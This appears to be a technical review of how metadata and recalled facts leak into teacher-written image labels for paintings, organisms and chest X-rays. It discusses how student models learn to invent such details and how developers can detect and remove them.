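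The emotional texts have a similar mismatch. Wang and colleagues say that the prompt excludes the scene and the historical context, but only the fallback prompt, used for 1% of paintings, tells the teacher not to describe what the painting depicts. For the other 99%, the teacher gets an average of 5.7 reactions per painting, which real viewers wrote for an earlier dataset, ArtEmis. It also gets the most common emotion and an instruction to combine all this with the painting's visual qualities. The reactions are useful evidence about mood, which is hard to judge from pixels, but the student won't receive them.

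For the historical texts, the pipeline searches Wikipedia's art pages, which are cut into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens. It compares each passage with the painting's title, artist, style and date and gives the teacher the five best matches. If even the best match has a similarity below 0.25, the teacher gets no reference text. Instead, it gets a sensible instruction to discuss the movement and period when it is unsure about the work. Wang and colleagues give the step between passages as 100 tokens. If that's right, neighbouring passages share 900 tokens, and the five best matches could be nearly identical.

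The merged caption is about 150 words long and combines the other four. The model that writes it isn't given the painting, so it can't tell which of two conflicting texts is right, and it has to preserve specific details from every perspective, including the historical one. A student model that trains on merged captions with only the image as input therefore loses the benefit of keeping the perspectives apart.

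Wang and colleagues then removed texts with non-Latin characters (a sign that the model had switched languages), texts under 30 words and exact duplicates, and they trimmed texts over 150 words. After this, 74,234 paintings still had texts from all four perspectives. None of these filters checks whether a text fits its painting or stays within its perspective.

### What low similarity proves

Wang and colleagues argue that the four perspectives contain distinct information. For 1,000 paintings, they used CLIP's text encoder to turn each text into a vector and computed the cosine similarity of every pair,

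$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages ran from 0.41 for narrative and formal texts to 0.52 for narrative and historical ones.

These numbers rule out close paraphrase, but they are hard to interpret further because there is nothing to compare them with. Two narrative texts about the same painting might score 0.9 or 0.6. A narrative text and a historical text about two *different* paintings might also score 0.5, in which case the figure would reflect the kinds of text rather than the paintings. Either comparison would be easy to run.

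Low similarity can also come from unwanted features of the texts. GalleryGPT's stock phrases, for example, make its texts less similar to Qwen's whatever the painting. Hallucinations also lower similarity, so a formal text that describes a window that isn't in the painting becomes less similar to the other three texts. A formal text about the wrong painting would be measured as an especially distinct perspective.

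The encoder probably didn't process all of each text either. *No Tokens Wasted*, a paper on captions for biomedical images, notes that models of this type usually train with text windows of under 77 tokens and cut off any text beyond that. The prompts ask for about 80 words, or roughly 100 tokens, so the comparison may leave out the last quarter of a typical text.

A low score also doesn't show that a text contains only material on its own subject. A narrative could include a sentence about the French Revolution that the historical text omits, and the two would still count as distinct. To find out whether the bans worked, someone would have to search the texts for forbidden material.

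### Scores from a judge model and from people

The judge model's ratings came closer to measuring this. Wang and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B rate the texts for 300 paintings from 1 to 5 on focus (whether the text is about the right aspect), accuracy and depth. The table's last two columns give the results of a search test.

| Text | Focus | Accuracy | Depth | Right painting first, Qwen search (%) | Right painting first, Jina search (%) |
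| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | 4.49 | 4.33 | 3.77 | 44.0 | 15.7 |
| Formal | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.03 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Emotional | 4.99 | 4.41 | 3.98 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| Historical | 4.86 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Merged | 4.64 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 45.1 | 16.7 |

The emotional texts got an almost perfect score for focus, although their prompt contains almost no prohibitions. A clear request and good reference material may be enough. Or the judge may not have been strict, since Wang and colleagues asked it only whether a text focused on the right aspect, not whether it also contained the wrong ones.

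The formal texts came last on all three scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the low depth score to the many valid ways of analysing a painting's form, but that shouldn't make a text less accurate. In an earlier draft they blamed the smaller model GalleryGPT is built on, which seems more likely. Training GalleryGPT on text from teacher models that hadn't seen the paintings may also have lowered the scores.

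Human annotators judged the formal texts more favourably. Nine annotators with graduate-level training compared MMArt texts with texts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 25 paintings, without knowing which was which. They preferred MMArt's in 67% of 312 judgements and Claude's in 28%. MMArt's lead was largest for formal analysis, where they chose its text 72% of the time, and smallest for history, at 60%. Both results can be right, because annotators can prefer a text that contains mistakes. Wang and colleagues don't report the prompt or metadata Claude received, so it's hard to know whether Claude was at a disadvantage.

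### Whether the title helps the search

For the search test, Wang and colleagues turned all 74,234 paintings into vectors and checked, for each of 1,000 texts, whether the nearest painting was the right one. The retrieval rate at rank one is the share of texts matched to the right painting. Guessing would succeed about once in 74,000 tries, so even the 7.8% rate for formal texts means that they contain information about particular paintings. Still, most paragraphs about diagonal composition and warm tones would suit many paintings.

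The narrative texts did far better, but their writer had the painting's title and GalleryGPT didn't. The gallery contains only images, so the search can't match titles directly, but a title could still help indirectly. For example, Monet's *Fishing Boats off Pourville* is loosely painted, and a teacher given the title can identify a few dark strokes as boats. The search model may also associate a famous title with its painting.

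The historical texts are evidence against a large effect from names alone. They were written with more metadata than any other texts and no ban on using it, yet retrieval with them found the right painting only 2.2% of the time. A movement or a biography applies to hundreds of paintings. But the prompt also prohibited describing anything visible, so this result doesn't settle whether a title improves a *visual* description. Wang and colleagues could test that by regenerating the 1,000 narratives from the image alone. Deleting the titles from the existing texts would test whether the titles themselves help match a text to its painting.

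Another reason to be careful with the 44% is that Alibaba's Qwen family supplied both the narrative writer and the search model. With a search model from a different developer, Jina, the rate fell to 15.7%. Rates for all the Qwen-written perspectives fell by a factor of nearly three or more, while GalleryGPT's fell by a factor of only about two. The order of the perspectives stayed the same, so narrative text is probably the best for finding a painting, but its margin depends on the search model.

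Combining perspectives didn't help much. The merged caption beat the narrative by 11 paintings out of 1,000, and mixtures of narrative with two other perspectives did worse than narrative alone (34.8% to 40.1%). Wang and colleagues had condensed such mixtures to about 80 words for a related test. If they used the same texts for this search, each sentence about mood or history replaced one about the scene.

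In that related test, image generators recreated each painting from its text. The formal texts gave the closest match in style and the narrative texts the worst, and leaving the historical text out of the mixture worsened the results most. But image generators are trained on many Rembrandts, so a text that names the artist or the Dutch Golden Age can reproduce the dark background without describing it. For Rembrandt's portrait of his wife as the goddess Flora, the historical text alone produced a generic portrait of the period that tended towards a male sitter.

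### BioCAP: captions confined to visible traits

For images of organisms, developers most want labels that describe visible anatomy. In *BIOCAP*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model caption the roughly ten million images in TreeOfLife-10M, which come with species names. Their student, BioCAP, is a CLIP-type model trained on both the species names and the captions. It doesn't generate text, so it identifies a species by comparing the image's vector with the vector for each candidate name and picking the closest.

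Zhang and colleagues explain with a simple model why captions should stick to traits. Let $z$ stand for the species' traits and $\epsilon$ for the circumstances of the photograph, such as pose and lighting. The image vector $x$ and caption vector $c$ each depend on both, plus some independent noise:

$$x = Az + G\epsilon + \eta_x, \qquad c = Bz + D\epsilon + \eta_c.$$

Training pulls matching images and captions together, so it strengthens whatever the two have in common. If $z$ and $\epsilon$ are independent and suitably scaled, that is

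$$\Sigma_{xc} = AB^\top + GD^\top.$$

The first term comes from traits and the second from circumstances. If a caption never mentions the lighting or the pose, $D = 0$, so the second term disappears and the student learns to encode traits.

The independence assumption is doubtful, since people photograph frogs near ponds. The model also treats visible and hidden traits alike. Suppose the teacher writes "white-tipped tail" for every picture of a species, even when a leaf covers the tail. Because the phrase is tied to the species, it counts as part of $B$ and helps the student classify. Better classification therefore can't prove that the captions describe their images.

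### How Zhang and colleagues prepared the reference text

The teacher needs a written description of anatomy because small details separate many species. It got the colours wrong when given only a photograph of a calliope hummingbird. Zhang and colleagues looked up each species on Wikipedia by its scientific name and kept the sections whose titles suggested a description of its appearance. They then used a language model, Qwen3 8B, to classify whether a passage described anything visible. A larger version, Qwen3 32B, copied the visual sentences word for word and left out details of habitat, behaviour and distribution.

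Withholding information from the teacher is a stronger safeguard than a ban, because a teacher that was never given the bird's range can't copy it into the caption, though it may still recall it. If a species had no usable description, Zhang and colleagues used the one for its genus, the next group up. They ended up with about 132,000 descriptions for 447,000 kinds of organism, or 29.5%. Descriptions of the exact species still cover 52% of the images, because common species have more photographs.

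Even a purely visual description covers a whole species, so parts of it may not apply to a given photograph. In the hummingbird's entry, adult males have wine-red streaks on the throat, while females and young birds have a pinkish wash on the flanks. The teacher model needs the photograph to determine which description applies. Its instructions are to use the excerpt "only to standardize correct terms that match visible traits" and to add nothing that isn't visible.

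The format examples show the teacher which traits matter for each kind of organism. TreeOfLife-10M covers 347 taxonomic classes, broad groups such as birds or insects. For each class, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, for six short captions with links to the photographs. Two people trained in biology and computer science checked every caption against its photograph. They kept at most three per class, 896 in all.

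The teacher, InternVL3 38B, then wrote one sentence per image. Each sentence had to start with the most diagnostic visible trait, add another distinctive one, include the species name, and mention the surroundings only if they helped to identify the organism. Captioning the whole collection took 12 high-end processors about 30 hours.

### What the captions did for the student

Across ten sets of species, BioCAP named 46.4% of images correctly, compared with 37.6% for its predecessor, BioCLIP, which was trained on the same images with names alone. To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained smaller versions on about a million images, varying the captions. In the table, the image-to-text search score is the percentage of bird and plant pictures for which the right human-written description ranked in the top ten.

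| Captions in training | Species classification | Image-to-text search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, only species names | 30.2 | 30.5 |
| A visual sentence from Wikipedia | 30.0 | 47.2 |
| Plain prompt | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| Trait prompt | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Trait prompt and format examples | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| Trait prompt, format examples and Wikipedia | 33.8 | 54.7 |

Captions from the plain prompt made classification worse than using no captions. The trait prompt raised it slightly above that baseline, and the examples and reference text added another three points. Sentences taken directly from Wikipedia did not improve classification. This suggests that captions have to describe the individual picture, not just attach typical traits to a name, but the evidence is weak because Wikipedia covers only 37% of the kinds of organism in this smaller set.

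Zhang and colleagues blame the plain captions' poor results on noise and inaccuracy. For a common elbow orchid, the plain caption describes a "tiny bug-like shape" on a stick, which would teach a student very little about orchids. But the plain captions in the published examples also leave out the species name, which most of the other captions include.

The appendix confirms that this comes from the prompts. The plain prompt is "Describe this image in short." The trait and full prompts both give the teacher the species name and require it in the caption. So the rise from 27.0 to 30.8 reflects two changes, and the name could account for a good part of it. A teacher given the name of an orchid won't describe the flower as an insect. Captions that include the name also give the student extra practice at matching images to names, which is the classification test.

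Extra practice with names probably doesn't explain all of the gains. All the students also trained on the names separately, and doubling the training time with names alone didn't produce the same gains. Both the trait prompt and the full prompt include the name, so the name can't explain the three-point difference between them. Zhang and colleagues would need a plain prompt with the name added, or a trait prompt without it, to separate the effect of the name from that of the traits, but they report neither.

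A further test makes the name look more important. The student compared a new image with one or five labelled photographs of each species, using no text, instead of matching images to names. Zhang and colleagues found only marginal differences between the kinds of caption on this test. If trait captions had taught the student to see anatomy much better, some of that improvement should have appeared here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that captions add variety within a species without pushing different species further apart. The results are also consistent with the captions mainly improving the link between pictures and words, including names.

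Some evidence points the other way. When Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph influenced its match with a bird's name, 47% of the influence fell within the box around the bird for BioCAP, compared with 43% for BioCLIP. Adding captions only for species that Wikipedia covers also raised accuracy on the other species from 43.5% to 46.6%, so the student seems to have learned something about anatomy that carries over to species without captions.

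### Human preferences and the size of the teacher

People preferred the captions from the full prompt. For 200 images, two people each picked the best of three captions on four criteria. For matching what is visible in the image, the full prompt's captions got 82.4% of the votes, the trait prompt's 11.9% and the plain prompt's 5.7%. Results for the other criteria, such as naming distinctive traits, were similar. The trait prompt's captions usually include the species name too, so the name can't explain the full prompt's lead over them.

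These votes don't show how often the winning captions are wrong. The 16 voters were an ecologist and 15 computer science students, and a student who has never seen a white-eared honeyeater may well pick the caption that sounds most like a field guide. In a third of cases, the two voters disagreed about which caption best matched the image. The full prompt also produced a caption for a grass that ends with a stray file name, which no filter had caught.

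The trait captions show what can happen when the teacher is given a name but no reference text. The trait caption for a red hot poker, a garden plant, mentions hummingbirds nearby. The other two captions don't mention hummingbirds, and the detail probably came from text about the plant in the teacher's training data. For the insect *Paranapiacaba significata*, the trait caption describes the white flower the insect is sitting on and calls the insect an ant.

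Using more than three format examples per class, or a teacher with more than 38 billion parameters, made little difference to the student's accuracy. The student classified 33.2% of images correctly with one example per class, and between 33.7% and 34.0% with three, five or seven. Increasing the teacher from 38 to 78 billion parameters raised accuracy from 33.8% to 33.9%, a smaller change than the one from generating a new set of examples. Teachers of similar size from two other model families gave 32.9% and 34.1%.

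With the full prompt, an 8-billion-parameter teacher produced a student that did worse in classification, at 31.7%. That student still beat the one taught by the 38-billion-parameter teacher with only the trait prompt, which scored 30.8%, and it also led in image-to-text search, by 49.4% to 44.6%. At least for organisms, a page of well-chosen reference text and examples helped more than a teacher almost five times the size.

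## How metadata and recalled facts enter labels, and what the student learns from them

The names and reference texts that improved BioCAP's captions can also cause knowledge leakage, and they are not its only source.

### How the information gets in

The simplest route is copying, as when a teacher takes a painter's name or the year 1887 from the catalogue entry in its prompt.

A teacher can also recall facts that nobody put in the prompt, either because it was given a name, as with the red hot poker and the hummingbirds, or because it recognises the picture. *ArtSeek* includes a test of recognition in which a model must give a painting's title and artist from its own knowledge or answer "UNKNOWN". A developer could run the same test on a teacher to find out which paintings it recognises, since the labels for those paintings are the most likely to contain recalled facts.

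Some labels identify a work without naming it. "One of about thirty canvases of this cathedral front, painted at different hours" fits Monet's views of Rouen and little else. The student receives only one canvas and can't learn from it that the others exist. But identifying a work isn't a problem in itself. "Soft watches droop over a branch and a ledge" identifies Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory* just as clearly, and everything it describes is visible.

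Labels also refer to objects outside the image. They may compare an X-ray with last month's, describe a portrait as facing its companion piece, or call a panel the left wing of an altarpiece. Teachers can get such statements from reports and catalogues, whose writers knew about the other object.

A label may mention the source text, as in "according to the catalogue". A student trained on such labels can learn to cite a catalogue it was never given. The phrase does show where the fact came from, but a prompt may ban such wording, as LLaVA-Med's did.

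### Why the student guesses

Let $x$ be the image, $m$ the hidden metadata and $y$ the label that the teacher wrote using both. The student receives only $x$. Across the training data, the labels for images that look like $x$ follow the distribution

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_m p(y \mid x, m)\, p(m \mid x),$$

where $p(m \mid x)$ is the probability of each possible record given only the picture. Training pushes the student towards this mixture, because its average loss on such images is

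$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(y \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\right).$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how much the labels vary for images that look the same, and the student can't reduce it. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the mixture and is zero only when they match. With enough data and capacity, the student therefore learns to guess $m$ and then write what the teacher would have written for that guess.

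Suppose a harbour scene could be by any of three artists, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every label names the artist. A student that always gives its top guess is wrong half the time. One that samples a name from these probabilities is wrong 62% of the time ($1 - 0.5^2 - 0.3^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.62$). On new paintings like this one, the average log loss for the name can't fall below 1.03 nats, however many paintings the developer adds to the training set. The student can get below that on the training paintings by memorising each one's artist, but this doesn't help with new paintings.

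Labels without names avoid this error. The label "Fishing boats at anchor under a low grey sky" is true no matter who painted the picture. A label could also include anything the three artists have in common, such as a country or a decade, if the picture supports it.

One wrong guess can lead to several false statements, because each token the student writes depends on the ones before it. If the training labels follow each artist's name with a birthplace and a remark about the artist's health, a student that picks the wrong name will probably add the wrong birthplace and the wrong illness. It will also sound confident, because the teacher that wrote the labels had the catalogue entry and didn't need to hedge with words like "possibly".

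*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes the same problem for agents that learn by copying a teacher. In one example, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with its goal at one end. The teacher is given the goal's location and goes straight there, but the student can see only a short distance. Half the demonstrations go left and half go right, so the student learns to step left or right at random until it happens to get near an end. Picking one direction and continuing would work much better, but the teacher never demonstrates that. In experiments, students learned best from teachers whose view was closest to their own. This is an argument for giving a captioning teacher the same image as the student and little else.

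*RAIL* (2026), which is also about agents, states that the problem disappears if, once the student's observation is fixed, the teacher's extra information doesn't change what the teacher does. For labels, that means $p(y \mid x, m) = p(y \mid x)$. This holds if the teacher writes only what the image shows, whatever the metadata contain. It also holds if the image already reveals what the metadata would add, for example because the artist's signature is legible.

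### Radiology reports that mention earlier scans

The best evidence that students learn this behaviour from their labels comes from chest X-rays, where radiologists rather than a teacher model wrote the labels. But the training loss is the same whoever writes the text, and a teacher that works from reports can also pass on their wording.

Radiology reports very often refer to earlier scans. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 words that often signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. The true share of reports with comparisons is probably lower, because the search term "change" also matches phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine".

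*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) trained MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model from Google, on such reports without giving it the patients' earlier studies. In the published examples, the model describes an enlarged heart as "unchanged" and writes that fluid around a lung has decreased, though it had only the current study in each case.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) tested most directly whether training labels cause a model to refer to information it wasn't given. They found that 43.0% of the reports their model RadTex generated referred to earlier examinations it hadn't received. When they deleted the sentences containing such references from the training reports and retrained the model from scratch, the invented references fell by 99.8%. A drop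 that large strongly suggests that the labels caused most of them.

The deletion lowered the F1 score for clinical findings by 4.0%, perhaps because some of the deleted sentences also described visible disease. It didn't harm the image encoder. In a separate comparison, a simple classifier using the encoder's features scored an AUC of 79.3% when the encoder was trained without the references and 78.7% when it was trained with them.

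The 99.8% figure probably overstates the improvement. Quigley and colleagues filtered the training text by searching for "prior" and "compar", and they used the same automatic labeller to clean the reports and to count references in the output. Comparisons phrased differently could therefore be missed both times. Their published sample from the final model describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance" and some fluid as "residual", and both phrases imply an earlier scan.

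### Rewriting the reports instead of deleting sentences

Rewriting a sentence should keep the visible findings that deleting it would lose. Ramesh and colleagues had GPT-3 reword sentences that mention earlier scans, and also trained a smaller model to delete only the words that refer to those scans. The smaller model's edits were closer to human ones (an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.56), so they used it to prepare their training data. It reduced the number of comparison words by 68% but left some fragments, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours". After retraining on the edited reports, their report-writing system scored slightly better against reference reports edited by experts. They illustrate the drop in invented comparisons with examples but don't count the comparisons.

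An editor that works from text alone can't repair every sentence. "Heart size is stable" doesn't show whether the heart is enlarged, so the only options are to delete the sentence or look at the X-ray. For their test set, Ramesh and colleagues asked a radiologist and two medical students to replace such phrases with a description of the heart's current state.

A later experiment seems to contradict the idea that cleaner labels help. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, had GPT-4 rewrite 19,806 reports, changing "Consolidation has worsened", for example, to "Consolidation is present". They then took a model trained on the original reports and fine-tuned it on the rewritten ones. The share of its reports that mentioned an earlier examination was 51.6% before this fine-tuning and 56.0%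 after. They conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem.

Their own counts suggest another explanation, which is that the rewritten reports still referred to earlier scans. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of these references, partly because it kept phrases like "increased opacity", which imply an earlier scan. That left 23,169 lines with references, or about 1.2 per report. After fine-tuning, the model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, close to the rate in its labels. The prompts also included the report's "comparison" section where there was one, so the student's input sometimes indicated that an earlier examination existed, but not what it showed.

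Banerjee and colleagues got much better results from DPO, using the rewritten report as the better answer and the original as the worse one. The model then wrote between 0.28 and 0.42 lines with references per report, down from 1.34. Fine-tuning makes everything in the rewritten report more probable, including the references GPT-4 missed. DPO trains the model on the difference between the two reports, so text they share has much less influence. But the version with the fewest references may be less accurate than the original model. A radiologist or a trainee checked 33 cases and found a clinically significant error in 85% of its reports, compared with 64% of the original model's.

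Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, argue against cleaning the data at all, because a model trained without comparisons can't make valid ones when a doctor supplies an earlier scan. This is a fair objection to deleting every comparison, but a developer can keep those whose earlier scan is part of the input. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* takes that approach by giving the model the patient's previous images and reports.

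Li, Liu and colleagues reduce historical references without changing the labels or the model's weights. They compare the model's internal activations on pairs of reports with and without such references, compute a direction from the difference, and shift the activations away from references as the model writes. On MIMIC-CXR, this lowered a classifier's score for historical references by about a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189. The method suppresses a behavior the model has already learned, so it's weaker evidence about the cause than Quigley and colleagues' retraining.

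### Answering from memory instead of the picture

Leakage could also teach a student to rely on what it knows about a subject when the image shows something else. Bin and colleagues noticed this kind of behaviour when GPT-4V mistook an obscure picture for a Vermeer and analysed it as one. Later tests measure this behaviour by altering a familiar object and asking a simple question about it.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures such as a five-legged puma and an Adidas shoe with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. Overall, 75.7% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer. The 17.05% average includes some new grid patterns, where the expected error was copying the surrounding cells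 rather than recalling a fact. For animals with an extra leg, where memory is the likelier explanation, accuracy was 2.12%.

When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image encoders' output, it got 95.26% of the leg counts right, so the encoders weren't the main problem, at least for legs. The full models didn't use the information the encoders provided. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture lowered the models' accuracy by a further two to six points.

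Newer models still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. They scored higher than the models in Vo and colleagues' test, but the pictures were different and the questions were multiple choice, so the higher score doesn't establish that models have improved.

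Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggers the wrong answers. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been altered. The models did worst when something was missing. For example, they gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time when an animal had one leg removed, but much less often when the picture had an extra part.

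Vision-language models don't always favour remembered facts over what an image shows. *Visual CounterFact*, a dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), contains pictures of objects in the wrong colour or size, such as a blue strawberry. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the wrong-colour pictures to compare two questions, one about the colour in the image and one about the colour the object usually has. It analyses only cases in which the model answers both correctly, such as "blue" and then "red" for the strawberry. In those cases, at least, the model can use either the image or its memory, and the wording of the question determines which.

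Leaked labels could produce the errors seen in these tests, but none of the tests varies the labels, so they can't establish the cause. Accurate captions might produce the same errors. Almost every photograph of a dog shows four legs, so a student that predicts "four" without counting is rarely penalised. The student's language model also learned about dogs from text before it was connected to an image encoder. Isolating leakage would require training two students on the same pictures, one with labels that include facts from metadata or recall that the pictures don't show and one without, and then testing both on altered pictures. The radiology retraining is the closest available experiment, but it measures invented comparisons, not errors about familiar objects.

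### When a name belongs in the label

Names are the right labels when the purpose is to recognise species or artists, as it was for BioCAP. In the harbour example, a student that gives the three artists probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has learned what the picture supports. But if it has to write one of those names into a description as a fact, the description claims more than the picture supports.

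Images can also contain identifying details that are easy to overlook. Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century critic, attributed paintings by small details such as the way an artist drew ears. A student that must tell two painters apart may learn to detect such details, even if no label describes them.

Walton and Harth (2026), in *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, trained a student to recover this kind of information. Their teacher supplies vectors rather than text. For each of 39,353 paintings, it combines an image vector with vectors for the date and period, the culture and artist, and the title and description. The student receives only the image and learns to reproduce the combination. It also learns to sort paintings into groups by culture, period and artist, and it sorted 86% of 2,987 validation paintings correctly.

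On a harder set of 730 paintings by artists around Raphael and by later copyists, the student attributed 724 correctly. Walton and Harth don't say that they kept these paintings out of training, so the student may have memorised some. Still, the validation result suggests that images contain a good deal of information about who painted them and when. A vector is also an easier target than a sentence, because it can fall between two possible artists, whereas naming the painter in a caption means choosing one.

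Walton and Harth keep attribution out of the first draft of a painting's description. A language model writes that draft from visual features, without metadata. The system then looks up the artists and dates of the five most similar paintings and treats them as hypotheses. For Picasso's *The Blue Room*, painted in 1901, the closest match was a study by André Lhote from about 1918. If the system had started from that date, the error could have affected the whole description.

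### Privileged information

In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist described a more general version of this problem, learning with privileged information, in which training examples come with extra information that the student won't have when it is in use. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) combines this with distillation, which trains one model on another's output. The teacher learns from the privileged description and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The student then learns to predict those probabilities from the ordinary input.

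A teacher model can use information the student won't see to improve a label without including that information in it. Suppose the teacher has a patient's biopsy result as well as the X-ray. The result can help it decide whether to label a faint shadow as a probable tumour, and the student may be able to learn what such shadows look like. If the label instead reads "a biopsy confirmed cancer", the student is trained to predict a procedure that the X-ray doesn't show.

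The question has come up again in self-distillation, where a language model learns from a copy of itself that is given extra ("privileged") information, such as a worked solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) finds that the benefit also depends on how the student is trained, and that changing the training can reverse the effect of the same reference material. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of these methods, ranks privileged information by how much of the answer it gives away. The more it gives away, the more likely the student is to memorise the answer instead of learning how to reach it. By that standard, a glossary of beetle anatomy is fairly safe to give a captioning teacher, but a catalogue entry with the painter's name and the story behind the picture is much riskier, because the teacher can copy it straight into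 the label.

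## Detecting and removing leaked information

A developer who gives catalogue entries to a teacher model needs to know how much of their content ended up in the labels. Some checks need only the labels and the metadata, so the developer can run them before training a student model.

### Searching for names and dates

The simplest check is to search each label for the title, artist, date or diagnosis in its own record. This catches exact copying across a whole dataset in minutes, but misses anything the teacher reworded, such as "the master of Delft" for Vermeer. It also raises false alarms. A painting called *Roses* usually shows roses, so its label may contain the word even if the teacher didn't copy the title.

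Names that the teacher recalled may not be in the record. Named-entity recognition, software that marks the people, places and organisations in a text, can find many of them. It usually sorts names into only a few types, so *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) adds a lookup of each name in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The lookup works only for names in the database, and many minor painters won't be in it.

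Neither search checks whether the picture supports what it finds. *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) adds an object detector to check whether the things a caption mentions are in the image. The check scored about 0.8 out of 1 on real images. In the invented painting of the woman in the grey shawl, it could probably find the letter, but no object detector can find the drowning, because that is an event rather than an object.

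### Guessing the hidden fact from the label

In a caption-only test, a developer tries to predict a fact, such as the artist, the species or the diagnosis, from the label text without the image or the metadata. The developer can train a classifier on some of the labels and test it on the rest, or have a language model guess. The prompts in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) for guessing personal details about the writer of online comments would be easy to adapt. With these prompts, the model gives its top three guesses and rates its certainty from 1 (a hunch based only on biases) to 5 (clear evidence in the text).

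The result needs a baseline because Van Gogh painted nearly 8% of the works collected for PaintingForm, so a classifier that always answers "Van Gogh" would be right that often without using the labels. Repeating the test with the labels shuffled among the paintings gives the chance level. If an image has several labels, they must also all go in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may simply recognise the wording.

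Predicting an image's class from its captions with above-chance accuracy doesn't prove leakage, because accurate descriptions of visible things are also informative. In *TextTeacher* (2026), a simple classifier that received only captions named the image's class correctly about 53% of the time. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) had a small vision-language model write five captions for each photograph of a bird, without telling it the species. They replaced any species or group names with a generic phrase and trained a classifier on the remaining text. The classifier chose the correct species out of 200 for 76.9% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Most of that accuracy presumably came from descriptions of visible plumage.

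To separate leaked information from visible information, the developer has to compare the label with the image. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the label and $m$ the hidden fact, and let $I(m;y)$ be the mutual information, meaning how much the label reduces uncertainty about the fact. The leak is $I(m;y \mid x)$, which is what the label adds for someone who already has the image. Since the label can't reveal more about the fact than the label and image together,

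$$I(m;y) \le I(m;x) + I(m;y \mid x), \quad\text{so}\quad I(m;y \mid x) \ge I(m;y) - I(m;x).$$

If labels predict the artist better than the pictures can, the excess must have leaked. The bird captions pass this test, since the best image-based system that Cagliyan and colleagues list scores 86.7%. But passing doesn't rule out leakage, because a label can reveal less than the image overall and still contain a fact that the image lacks. A weak image classifier could also make labels appear to contain leaked information when they don't. Another good control is to have the same teacher write a second set of labels without the metadata and compare how well the two sets predict the fact.

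### Identity without a name

Privacy researchers have studied for decades what a text still reveals after someone deletes the names. They distinguish direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, such as an occupation or date of birth, which identify someone only in combination. Paintings have quasi-identifiers too. "A Dutch militia company, painted in 1642" includes neither a title nor an artist's name, but most people who know the period would think of Rembrandt's *The Night Watch*. PaintingForm's ban on titles and artists' names would not exclude that description.

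Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, masked the identifying details in Wikipedia biographies, court rulings and synthetic clinical notes, then tried to recover them. Their system searched a collection of background documents for relevant passages, and a language model used those passages to fill in each gap. The system recovered up to 80% of the masked details, and did better with more background material. In the most generous setting, the collection included the original document, which makes the task much easier. That setting is still relevant to labels for famous paintings, because the teacher may have trained on the text the developer is trying to hide.

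Cagliyan and colleagues added one typical phrase for the correct species to each caption for the 20 bird species that their classifier most often got wrong, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. A teacher model could have the same effect without naming the species if it described the usual markings based on the species' identity, even if a branch hides those markings in the photograph.

*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) proposes a rule that could find some of these phrases. The rule excludes a word from the training targets if it appears in only one person's records, and developers can raise that threshold or apply the rule to longer phrases. In a painting dataset, it would flag a remark that appears in the labels of only one work. But it would also flag mentions of Dalí's soft watches, which the student can see in the image.

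### Captions that gave away the size of the lesion

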